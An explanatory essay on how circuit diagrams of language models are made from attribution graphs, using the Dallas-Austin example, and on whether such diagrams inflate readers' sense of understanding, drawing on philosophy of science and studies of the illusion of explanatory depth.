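# Circuit diagrams and the illusion of understanding a neural network

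## What a circuit diagram shows and what it means to overrate one's understanding

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, so even its builders cannot tell just by reading them how it produces an output. Researchers look for smaller pieces that a person can interpret and work out how those pieces affect one another. They often publish the result as a circuit diagram, a handful of labelled boxes joined by arrows.

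Most people can follow a circuit diagram of a neural network in a minute or two. Whether they then understand the network as well as they think they do is an empirical question. Answering it requires knowing what the boxes and arrows stand for, and having a way to measure the gap between how well people think they understand the network and what they can do with that understanding.

### From prompt to next token

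A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately using simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

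A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes neurons hard to use as the parts of a diagram, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside the network that is active when the input has some recognisable property, such as containing the word "Dallas" or mentioning Texas law. A circuit is a set of features or other components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

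*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that "circuit" originally had a fairly strict meaning, in which the connections are the network's own weights, but that many later papers apply it to almost any group of components with computed links between them. The difference matters because weights stay the same on every input, whereas the connections in the diagrams described below hold for a single prompt.

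### How researchers make the figure

The best-known recent diagrams come from a method that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in March 2025. The method computes an attribution graph, which shows how active features contribute to one another and to the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Two months later, Anthropic released code for running the method on open models and a website for browsing the graphs. The company's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

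Researchers first train a second network, a "cross-layer transcoder", to stand in for the model's MLPs. Its units are the features. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The feature activities at layer ℓ are a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W x_ℓ), where x_ℓ is the running total, W is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at a layer is the sum of what all features up to that layer write there. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output, and penalises features for being active. The penalty makes the result readable by keeping the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder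 gives a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it.

They then pick one prompt and correct the approximation for that prompt alone. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate as a fixed quantity. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, representing computation the replacement model failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. The researchers also fix attention at the original model's pattern, which gives them a *local* replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this model behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. Even on that input, the two models may produce the same output through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local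 model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it on either side.

Fixing attention and bypassing the MLPs makes the arithmetic simple. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two in the local replacement model. If a "Dallas" feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 (the numbers are invented). Adding up everything that arrives at a feature gives its total input. The sum has no term for why attention moved information from one word to another, because the researchers held attention fixed.

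Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so software prunes them. It makes all the contributions positive and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the series A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. The software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for roughly 98 per cent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they set them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. On one prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 shrinks the graph from 236 nodes to 27. For the Haiku paper, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes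 of interest in advance so that pruning would not remove them.

The steps so far are mostly automated, but a person then names each feature by looking at snippets of text on which it is active and at the tokens it makes more likely. These names can be wrong, and addition is a rare case where researchers can check them, because they can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did so, they found that they had made many mistakes by relying on text snippets alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They ask how much worse the labelling must be for features involved in refusing requests, where there are dozens of gradations and no complete table of cases to check against. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*,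 researchers often do not run causal tests on automatically generated labels.

Several features usually do similar work, so the researcher groups them in one box, called a supernode. Which features count as similar depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and they share a box because only the initial D matters there. Some boxes contain odd features, such as the "Michael Jordan" box in another example, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

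In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that covered all the cases they needed. Since then, the pipeline in *ADAG* (2026) has automated both clustering features and writing the descriptions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model a list of feature descriptions and ask it to sort them. This costs between a few cents and about 60 cents a graph, whereas a researcher needs one or two hours to do the same work. In the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison, annotators compressed each graph by placing, on average, about 34 features in 6.6 boxes and leaving out the rest. Experts still do the last step by hand in some work, such as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

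Finally, someone redraws the graph for publication and chooses which boxes and arrows to show. This tends to remove dull but necessary parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Lindsey and colleagues call their figures "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and say the figures capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They publish an interactive version of the fuller graph beside each one.

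### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training data.

In the published diagram, the words of the prompt lead to boxes for "Dallas", "state" and "capital". An arrow runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", with some contribution from "state", and another runs from "capital" to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin", which leads to the output.

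The "Texas" box stands for a group of features that were active on this prompt and that a researcher judged to be about Texas. One of them responds to text on law and government in Texas, which has little bearing on the question. The box does not mean that Haiku has a single unit for Texas, or that these features do nothing else on other prompts. The "Say Austin" box stands for a group of features that make the token "Austin" more likely. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that in the local replacement model, on this sentence and with attention held fixed, activity in the first group raises activity in the second. The arrow is a hypothesis about Haiku itself, which the researchers then have to test.

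The researchers tested the diagram by returning to the original model and forcing each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the activity of the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" roughly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce a word that was not a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and took the "California" features from that run. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the Dallas run, the model answered "Sacramento".

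The changes in the model's answers are the strongest part of this evidence, because the interventions are less likely to produce them automatically. Ameisen and colleagues concede that when one feature acts directly on another, their method of intervening nearly forces the expected effect to appear, so agreement between neighbouring boxes is weak confirmation.

There is also some evidence that the middle step occurs in other prompts. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts of the same form, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country, and ran them on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Their pipeline found a box for the middle step in 97 of them, and suppressing that box reduced the probability of the correct answer.

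The Dallas diagram has better support than most, but it is still easy to read too much into it. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route exists alongside direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. A reader who concludes that the model reasons its way to Austin instead of relying on a learned association is therefore only half right. The diagram also doesn't automatically apply to other prompts, and the researchers had to compute a new graph for Oakland.

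### Being persuaded, feeling sure, trusting and knowing

A blogger who reviewed *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* wrote that the Dallas example "felt like watching it reason". That feeling is probably common, but it doesn't show what the blogger could have predicted about Haiku afterwards.

People easily confuse several reactions to a diagram. Finding it persuasive means accepting its account of the network as correct. Perceived understanding is the feeling that one understands the mechanism, and researchers measure it by asking people, for example, to rate the statement "I could explain why the model answered Austin". Trust concerns the model and its outputs, and it becomes over-reliance when a person accepts a false output. Measured understanding is how well someone explains the system or predicts its behaviour when tested.

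Following a circuit diagram, believing it is accurate, feeling that one understands the mechanism and trusting the model do not always go together. A sceptical reviewer may follow every arrow in the Dallas diagram and still not be persuaded that Haiku works that way. A reader may feel that the mechanism is now clear and trust the model less because they noticed the shortcut. Plenty of people trust a chatbot on geography without having seen a diagram of how it works.

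The Dallas experiments supply good test questions because the answers are on record. What kind of word does the model produce when researchers suppress "say a capital"? What happens to "say a capital" when they suppress "Dallas"? Does the two-step path rule out a direct link from Dallas to Austin? Someone who remembers only the diagram's main path could probably answer the first two by following the arrows but would likely miss the third. A stricter test would be to predict the model's output on new prompts. Researchers call success at this simulatability.

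### The calibration gap

To overrate one's understanding is to have more of the perceived kind than of the measured kind. (Psychologists call the everyday version, which lasts until someone asks for an explanation, the illusion of explanatory depth.) Comparing the two requires a common scale. Suppose a person gives a rating x on a scale with k points, from 1 to k. Rescale it as

r = (x − 1)/(k − 1),

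so that the lowest rating becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Let a be the proportion of test items the person gets right. The calibration gap is then

g = r − a.

It runs from −1 to 1, but a positive value does not necessarily mean overconfidence, nor zero perfect self-knowledge. A person who ticks 3 out of 5 gets r = 0.5, but has not claimed to know the answers to half of any set of questions. Lincroft and colleagues, who rescale five-point ratings the same way, make the same caveat and treat the conversion as a way to display results. The value of a also depends on the test, so an examiner can raise or lower g by writing harder or easier questions. Guessing distorts g too. On questions with four options, a complete beginner scores about 0.25 by chance, so one who honestly gives the lowest rating gets a g of about −0.25 and looks underconfident.

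Comparing two groups avoids much of this trouble. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 80 people to read the same written account of the Dallas circuit, 40 with the diagram and 40 without. Everyone rates their understanding on a five-point scale and then takes a ten-item test. The table gives invented results for this test and for an easier one on which everyone gets two more items right.

| Group | Mean rating | r | a | g | a, easier test | g, easier test |
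|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Text and diagram | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Someone who saw only the diagram group would call it overconfident on the original test and perfectly calibrated on the easier one, though these are the same people with the same opinion of themselves. The difference between the groups is 0.15 on both tests. Written out, it is

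(0.75 − 0.55) − (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The diagram raised people's test scores by half an item out of ten, and raised their ratings of their own understanding by four times as much on the common scale. Subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels any constant error in converting ratings to proportions, as well as the effect of any change in the test that helps or hurts both groups equally.

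The comparison can still mislead if the diagram changes how people use the rating scale, or if one group is already near the top of it, because the errors then no longer cancel. The order of rating and testing also matters. In the invented study, people rate themselves before they see the test. Participants in the PatchLens study rated their understanding just after answering questions on the same material, which may well have made them more aware of what they didn't know. Either order is defensible as long as both groups follow it, but gaps aren't comparable across studies that use different orders.

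The ratings and scores are also worth looking at separately, because a difference of 0.15 could equally come from a diagram that left ratings unchanged and lowered scores by 0.15. That diagram would be bad, but it would not have inflated anyone's perceived understanding.

### What would count for and against

Researchers can therefore test the claim that circuit diagrams inflate perceived understanding by randomly giving people the same account with or without its diagram. If the claim is right, those with the diagram should rate their understanding higher, but their test scores should rise by less than their ratings or not at all. The claim would gain further support if a scrambled diagram, with features randomly sorted into boxes under plausible labels, raised ratings as much as the real one, because the feeling of understanding would then depend little on what the boxes contain.

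It would count against the claim if readers' scores rose as much as their ratings of their own understanding, since the diagram would then be teaching them. It would also count against the claim if the ratings did not change, or if the gap between ratings and scores shrank. The gap could plausibly shrink, because a diagram that includes its error nodes might show readers how much is missing better than a paragraph of caveats does.

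No published experiment appears to have compared how well readers think they understand a circuit diagram with how well they do on a test of it. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is less relevant than it seems. A diagram's omissions do not show that readers overrate their understanding, because readers may know that most of the computation is missing. A later test that overturns a published circuit shows that the account was wrong, but not how sure its readers were. Ratings of how convincing a figure looks, or of how far people trust the model afterwards, cannot show overconfidence unless researchers also test understanding. People can also badly overrate their understanding of a diagram that is entirely correct. The results may differ between readers, since a researcher using the interactive graph sees a different diagram from a newspaper reader looking at the seven-box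 version.

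## Philosophical arguments about diagrams and the feeling of understanding

Philosophers of science distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding long before circuit diagrams of language models existed. Their arguments give reasons to expect readers of these diagrams to overrate what they know, and help tell useful simplifications from misleading ones. But the philosophers did not test such readers, so their arguments cannot establish how often this happens.

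### Why the feeling is a poor guide

People often accept an explanation because it feels right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although scientists rely on it as much as everyone else. Darwin had the feeling about natural selection, which was correct, but the physician Galen presumably also had it when he wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout thinks the feeling comes largely from hindsight bias and overconfidence bias.

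His evidence for hindsight bias includes a study by the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various outcomes were. Of those asked three to six months later to recall their estimates, 84 per cent remembered them as more accurate than they had been. In a study of overconfidence, people answered questions about common causes of death. When they put their odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time.

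Trout worries most that people who feel they understand something tend to stop looking for other explanations. A reader of the Dallas diagram already knows that the model answered "Austin", and all the arrows lead there. The route through Texas can then seem like the only one the model could have taken, so the reader sees little reason to ask about a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

As Ylikoski (2009) points out in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, this evidence is weakened because it concerns confidence in general and some psychologists dispute the methods behind it. Ylikoski relies instead on experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, who directly tested people's confidence in their explanations. He and the philosopher Henk de Regt also think Trout goes too far in dismissing the notion of understanding itself because the feeling is unreliable.

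### Why scientists may overrate their understanding

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a thing can work out what would happen if conditions were different, and can show this by controlling, predicting or explaining it. The more of these what-if questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. By this standard, a person who can recite "Dallas, Texas, Austin" but doesn't know what happens when researchers suppress the "say a capital" features understands very little.

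Ylikoski gives five reasons to suspect that scientists also overrate their understanding. They have the same minds as everyone else. Journals give them detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for stating explanations. When they study something new, they have no expert answer to check theirs against. They also have to judge work outside their own specialty, often by reputation, and they tend to choose theories based on what those theories might explain one day. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They rarely have a complete table of cases to check against, as they do for addition, and a diagram of one short prompt can appeal to them because they hope to explain whole models.

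He then proposes seven possible causes of the overestimate:

- People don't question familiar things.
- They mistake describing an event for explaining it.
- They use "explanation" loosely, so an account that is easy to use may get credit for being accurate.
- They leave it unclear what exactly they are explaining.
- They reason in circles without noticing.
- They treat confidence that a hypothesis is true as if it were understanding.
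- They confuse understanding a theory or model with understanding the thing it represents.

Ylikoski calls the list speculative, though testable, and allows that some of these causes could make scientists underrate themselves.

Circular reasoning is a danger with circuit diagrams. Saying that Haiku answered "Austin" because the "say Austin" box was active nearly restates the answer, so the explanation has to come from the earlier boxes. Researchers are probably in more danger than casual readers of mistaking knowledge of the replacement model for knowledge of the original, because becoming fluent in attribution graphs teaches them a great deal about replacement models.

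### How something could work and how it does work

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes "how-possibly" accounts, which describe parts that would produce a behaviour if they existed, from "how-actually" accounts, which describe the real parts, what they do and how they fit together. Accurate prediction does not show which kind of account a scientist has. For example, a slide rule multiplies correctly, but most people don't multiply the way a slide rule does.

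Craver's main example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse in a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for it, in which the sodium current is

I = G × m³h × (V − V_Na).

Here G is the greatest possible conductance, V − V_Na is the electrical force driving the sodium, and m and h change with voltage and time. The factor m³h can be read as the probability that three particles in the cell's membrane have all moved into place, each with probability m, and that a blocking particle is out of the way, with probability h. The equations predicted the pulse so well that Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize. But they warned that this accuracy was no evidence for the particles, because very different equations would probably have done equally well. Later researchers found that the sodium passes through proteins that change shape, and that the particles do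 not exist.

The Dallas diagram began as a how-possibly account. Interventions on Haiku moved it partway towards a how-actually account, since swapping "Texas" features for "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". Craver lists five marks of a real part: it can be manipulated in this way, has a stable set of properties, can be detected by independent methods, exists in ordinary conditions and is relevant to the behaviour in question. The "Texas" features fare well on relevance and ordinary conditions, because they are active on the unaltered prompt. They have less support from independent methods, since they all come from one trained transcoder. A stronger case would require finding the same group with a different method.

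### Words that fill a gap

Craver uses the term "mechanism sketch" for an account of a mechanism that has pieces missing. He has no objection to a sketch that marks its gaps with a question mark or a black box. Filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" are a problem because they name an activity without saying what it is, and people who forget that the word is only a placeholder have an illusion of understanding.

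"Channel" was once such a word. Around 1970, before anyone had isolated the proteins, prominent biophysicists at meetings would ask speakers who said "channel" to state that the word implied no particular mechanism. The word did no harm while everyone remembered that, and it later became the name for the proteins themselves.

Craver says box-and-arrow diagrams often give only the illusion of understanding. A box labeled with a filler term looks like a real component, and an arrow can hide an unknown process. The format doesn't prevent this, because anyone can draw almost anything as boxes and arrows.

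Suppose a diagram shows a "harmful request" box leading to a "refuse" box. The "harmful request" label only describes what the features respond to, not how the model tells a harmful question about chemistry from an innocent one. A reader who wants to know how the model recognises harmful requests may mistake the label for an explanation.

Craver's criticism does not apply equally to every circuit diagram. In an attribution graph, each feature has a measured activity and each arrow has a number that anyone can compute, which many psychologists' flow charts lacked. But the numbers describe the local replacement model, and the published label replaces them with a word. Error nodes help because, like Craver's question marks, they mark where an account is missing. If someone redraws the graph without them, readers can no longer see those gaps. Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, which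 the diagram does not mark.

### What a diagram makes easier

Larkin and Simon (1987) make a good case for diagrams in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. The two are computationally equivalent only if conclusions that are quick and easy to draw from one are also quick and easy to draw from the other. A diagram and a paragraph can therefore contain the same facts while one takes far more work to use.

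Larkin and Simon modelled how a solver would tackle problems in physics and geometry to show what takes effort. In a list of sentences, the facts needed for a single step may be far apart, and the solver has to search for each one. A diagram puts related facts in the same place. In their rough estimate for a geometry example, if a search takes the solver through half of 48 items on average, finding ten separate facts means checking about 240 items. When those facts are grouped in two places, the number falls to about 48. Larkin and Simon call such estimates extremely conservative, partly because a person may be able to search for two or three things at once. The figures come from an analysis of the task, not from timing people. They think diagrams help even more with recognition, since people see shapes and angles in them with almost no effort.

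Diagrams of things that have no shape, such as supply and demand curves in economics, have the same advantage, so circuit diagrams should have it too. A reader who wants to know what suppressing "Dallas" would do can follow the arrows out of that box, whereas someone with a written description has to collect the connections from several sentences. This is a reason to expect diagrams to improve measured understanding as well as the feeling of understanding.

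Larkin and Simon argue that a diagram helps only if it groups facts that people need to use together and the reader knows how to use it. A reader who assumes that a box is a single unit, or that an arrow is a permanent connection, will still draw conclusions quickly, but many of them will be wrong.

Their argument also compares representations with the same content, so it can justify drawing the seven boxes instead of listing them, but not reducing the graph to seven boxes, which discards information. Because the diagram has no arrow from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", readers can wrongly conclude at a glance that no direct connections exist.

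### When leaving things out does harm

Philosophers who defend idealisation, or deliberate simplification, argue that it can produce understanding by showing which details make no difference. Although Craver is suspicious of boxes, he agrees that a complete description of a mechanism would contain too much to enlighten anyone. Ylikoski adds that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse, because people cannot tell which parts matter.

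Whether a detail is relevant depends on the question. Ylikoski recommends stating the question as a contrast, asking why one thing happened *rather than* another. This works well on the Dallas diagram:

| Question | Does leaving out the direct Dallas–Austin connections matter? |
|---|---|
| Why "Austin" rather than "Sacramento"? | Not much. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones changes the answer accordingly. |
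| Why "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a capital? | Not much. The answer depends on "say a capital". |
| Why two steps rather than a learned association? | Yes. The model uses both, so the question rests on a mistake. |

Omitting a detail from a diagram is harmless if including it would not change the answer to the reader's question. The omission is misleading if including the detail would change the answer and the reader has no way of knowing that anything is missing. The same figure can therefore be fine in a paper about how a model selects a capital and misleading in an article about whether models reason.

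Researchers also risk treating a diagram's simplicity as a fact about the model. Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, suspect that something similar has happened in psychology. They note that psychologists have explained emotion, moral judgement, learning and decision-making with theories that mostly have two factors each. They doubt that the mind is so simple in so many areas, and they blame the limits of human reasoning, psychologists' training and a reliance on plain language and simple pictures to communicate results. If they are right, the small number of boxes in a typical circuit diagram may reflect what people can take in as much as what the model does.

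### Whether a large model can fit in a diagram

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a large model can be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times the size of a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, it would suggest that engineers could have built a much smaller model to do the same job.

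They also argue that compression loses the rare and awkward cases. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs that no simple rule covers, and these are often the inputs that matter for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has worked on himself.

The argument about size is convincing against anyone who claims to have explained a whole model in one figure, but it is weaker against a diagram of a single prompt. A short account of how Haiku completes one sentence does not imply that the rest of Haiku is unnecessary, because Haiku needs the rest for other sentences. The argument about awkward cases is harder to answer. Readers learn little about unusual prompts from a diagram of an ordinary one, and a reader who generalises from it will probably go wrong where mistakes do the most harm.

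Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a model can handle inputs it has never seen only because it has picked up regularities in its training data, and that a shorter description can capture any such regularity. They conclude that the model's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it.

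This gives them a definition of a good explanation. Let x_i be the model's activations at layer i, and let s_i be the activations the explanation predicts there. The explanation is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that s_i closely matches x_i at every layer. Matching only the final outputs gives what they call behavioural faithfulness, which a slide rule would also have as an account of human multiplication. Their distinction is a more exact version of Craver's. (A companion paper uses explanatory virtues to evaluate interpretability methods.)

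The choice of inputs matters a lot for attribution graphs. A local replacement model's corrections guarantee that it matches the original model at every layer on the prompt it was built for, even if its features are poor. The definition is a real test only when it is applied to many prompts or without the corrections.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models may have memorised answers or rely on a jumble of faulty rules. They also accept that a short description need not be intelligible, just as a compressed computer file is smaller than the original but no easier to read. Their argument that compressible models are understandable depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the claim that people can understand the algorithms that models learn. They present the principle as a conjecture and say that mechanistic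 interpretability is intractable without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is an unsupported assumption. Neither side can settle this by argument, and the principle may well be true of only some behaviours.

### Whether an incomplete explanation is an illusion

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists who use AI tools may come to believe they understand more about the world than they do. They were writing about AI as a research tool, so their warning applies only indirectly to diagrams of the AI itself.

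Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue more broadly that scientists usually understand less than they believe. They think models that predict well add to this overconfidence. In the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but the reason he gave was wrong and would have failed on slight variations of the problem. Someone who correctly predicts what a neural network does after seeing its diagram could also have the wrong explanation, which is a reason to include altered prompts in any test of understanding.

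Shiffrin and colleagues list nine overlapping illusions, some of which concern other people's understanding. People may admit they don't understand something but still believe that experts do, or assume that whoever explained it understands it fully. Circuit diagrams could easily encourage these beliefs in the public. A newspaper reader might rate their own grasp of Haiku as poor and still believe that Anthropic knows how it works. A calibration gap based on people's ratings of their own understanding would not detect that belief.

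The psychologist Daniel Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that explanations are always incomplete, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. He would keep the word for cases such as when scientists ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how limited their explanation is. This seems right. Lindsey and colleagues warn readers about what their circuit diagrams leave out, so they are not under an illusion in Heck's sense, though a reader who skips the warning may be.

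Heck thinks scientists can expose the worst illusions by recording precise, falsifiable predictions before they see the data. One test he recommends is checking whether a manipulation changes only the part of a model that it should. The Dallas experiments tested this by checking that suppressing "Dallas" did not affect "say a capital". Before intervening, researchers can also write down which boxes should change, so that they can't later convince themselves they expected the result all along.

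## Experiments on how well people think they understand mechanisms

Ylikoski's argument draws on experiments from a 2002 paper by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people about zippers, toilets and helicopters, so their results bear on neural networks only by analogy. Their method made people reconsider how much they understood, though later researchers have argued over what it measures.

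### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1, for a shallow understanding, to 7, for an expert one. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items and wrote a detailed, step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe this procedure, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated it with some changes. For each item they explained, participants gave five ratings:

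1. Before explaining anything, they rated their understanding.
2. After writing the explanation, they rated it again.
3. They answered a diagnostic question about the mechanism and gave a third rating. For a manual air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
4. They read a short expert explanation and, in light of it, re-rated the understanding they had had before reading it.
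5. They rated the understanding they had now.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell moderately after they tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor report an effect size of d = 0.49, which Johnson and colleagues calculated from two of the original studies. Because d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the average rating fell by about half the typical spread. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen first rating would be higher than a randomly chosen later one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nothing had changed.

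Rozenblit and Keil found no such fall for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much smaller falls for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots. This suggests that the fall for mechanisms isn't just a result of general overconfidence. One likely reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a capital by trying to name it. It is harder for them to tell in advance whether they can explain how a helicopter works, because the explanation has no obvious end.

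The first participants were Yale students. According to the blog Skeptophilia, Rozenblit and Keil got the same result with less educated people and with younger people. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion in schoolchildren, again for devices but not for procedures. They also had adults rate the children's explanations, which is useful because these ratings don't depend on the children's opinions of themselves.

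Researchers usually measure the illusion by the drop from the first rating to the second, but this concerns knowledge people already had before the experiment. Someone who has just studied the Dallas diagram is like a participant giving the fifth rating, who has just read an expert's explanation. The procedure ends with that rating and does not test whether it is justified.

### Seeing the parts

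Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes. People looking at a device can see its parts and work out some of what the parts do, and they mistake this for knowing how the parts interact. They also confuse levels of explanation. A driver who knows that the brake pedal slows the wheels may think they know how brakes work, without knowing what happens between the pedal and the wheels. And while people often retell films, they rarely have to explain devices, so they seldom find out that they can't. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, adds that people do have skeletal expectations about how things work, which guide the explanations they put together on the spot.

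People may retain little from seeing the parts of an object. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes research in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. These parts are all in plain view, and many people use a bicycle every week.

Rozenblit and Keil also found that people rated their understanding higher at first for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. If seeing parts causes the higher ratings, a circuit diagram could inflate perceived understanding by giving a network some visible parts. But Zemla and Corral point out that devices whose parts are mostly visible also tend to have fewer parts, so people may really understand them better.

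To separate the two, they randomly assigned 329 undergraduates to see pictures of 41 devices either whole or with the parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. Everyone answered "How well do you understand how a ___ works?" on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.37 for people who saw whole devices and 4.22 for people who saw the parts, or about 0.73 and 0.54 on the 0-to-1 scale used for the calibration gap. Ratings were higher for the whole view on 40 of the 41 devices, and the spray bottle showed almost no difference.

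This is evidence against the simple idea that any picture of a mechanism makes people feel they understand it. It doesn't show that circuit diagrams are harmless, because a photograph of a stapler in six pieces doesn't show what the pieces do, whereas the published Dallas diagram has a name in every box and arrows that give an order. The interactive attribution graph, with its many nodes and its error nodes, is probably closer to an open car engine, in which people see many things they can't name. The full graph may therefore lower people's ratings of their understanding and the redrawn figure may raise them, though nobody has tested this.

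Zemla and Corral also did not test how well the students understood the devices in this experiment, so we can't tell which group judged its understanding more accurately. A picture can raise confidence without teaching anything. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

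### What people think they are rating

Zemla and Corral think people gave lower ratings when they saw the parts because the pictures changed how they understood the question. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves work. People who give a high rating may therefore be honestly reporting that they know how to use the device. In a second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions, which people answered without feedback before rating their understanding. People who got questions about mechanisms gave lower ratings than people who got questions about functions.

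If people first rate how well they can use an object and later rate how well they understand its mechanism, a fall between the ratings does not mean that they overrated anything in the standard procedure. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 undergraduates, who rated 15 objects and explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Some got the original instructions, and others were told from the start to rate how deeply they understood the objects' physical workings. With the more specific instructions, ratings fell less for the zipper and did not fall for the pump. Zemla and Corral describe a similar effect in work by Alter and colleagues, who asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work.

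The result is less precise than it looks. Judging by the number of observations in the combined analysis, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz treated each person's ratings of two objects as if they came from different people. A second part of their study also went against their expectations. They asked some participants to list objects similar to the zipper or the pump and compare them, hoping this would produce deeper explanations. The explanations stayed shallow, and ratings fell further than they did for participants who had only described what the object looked like.

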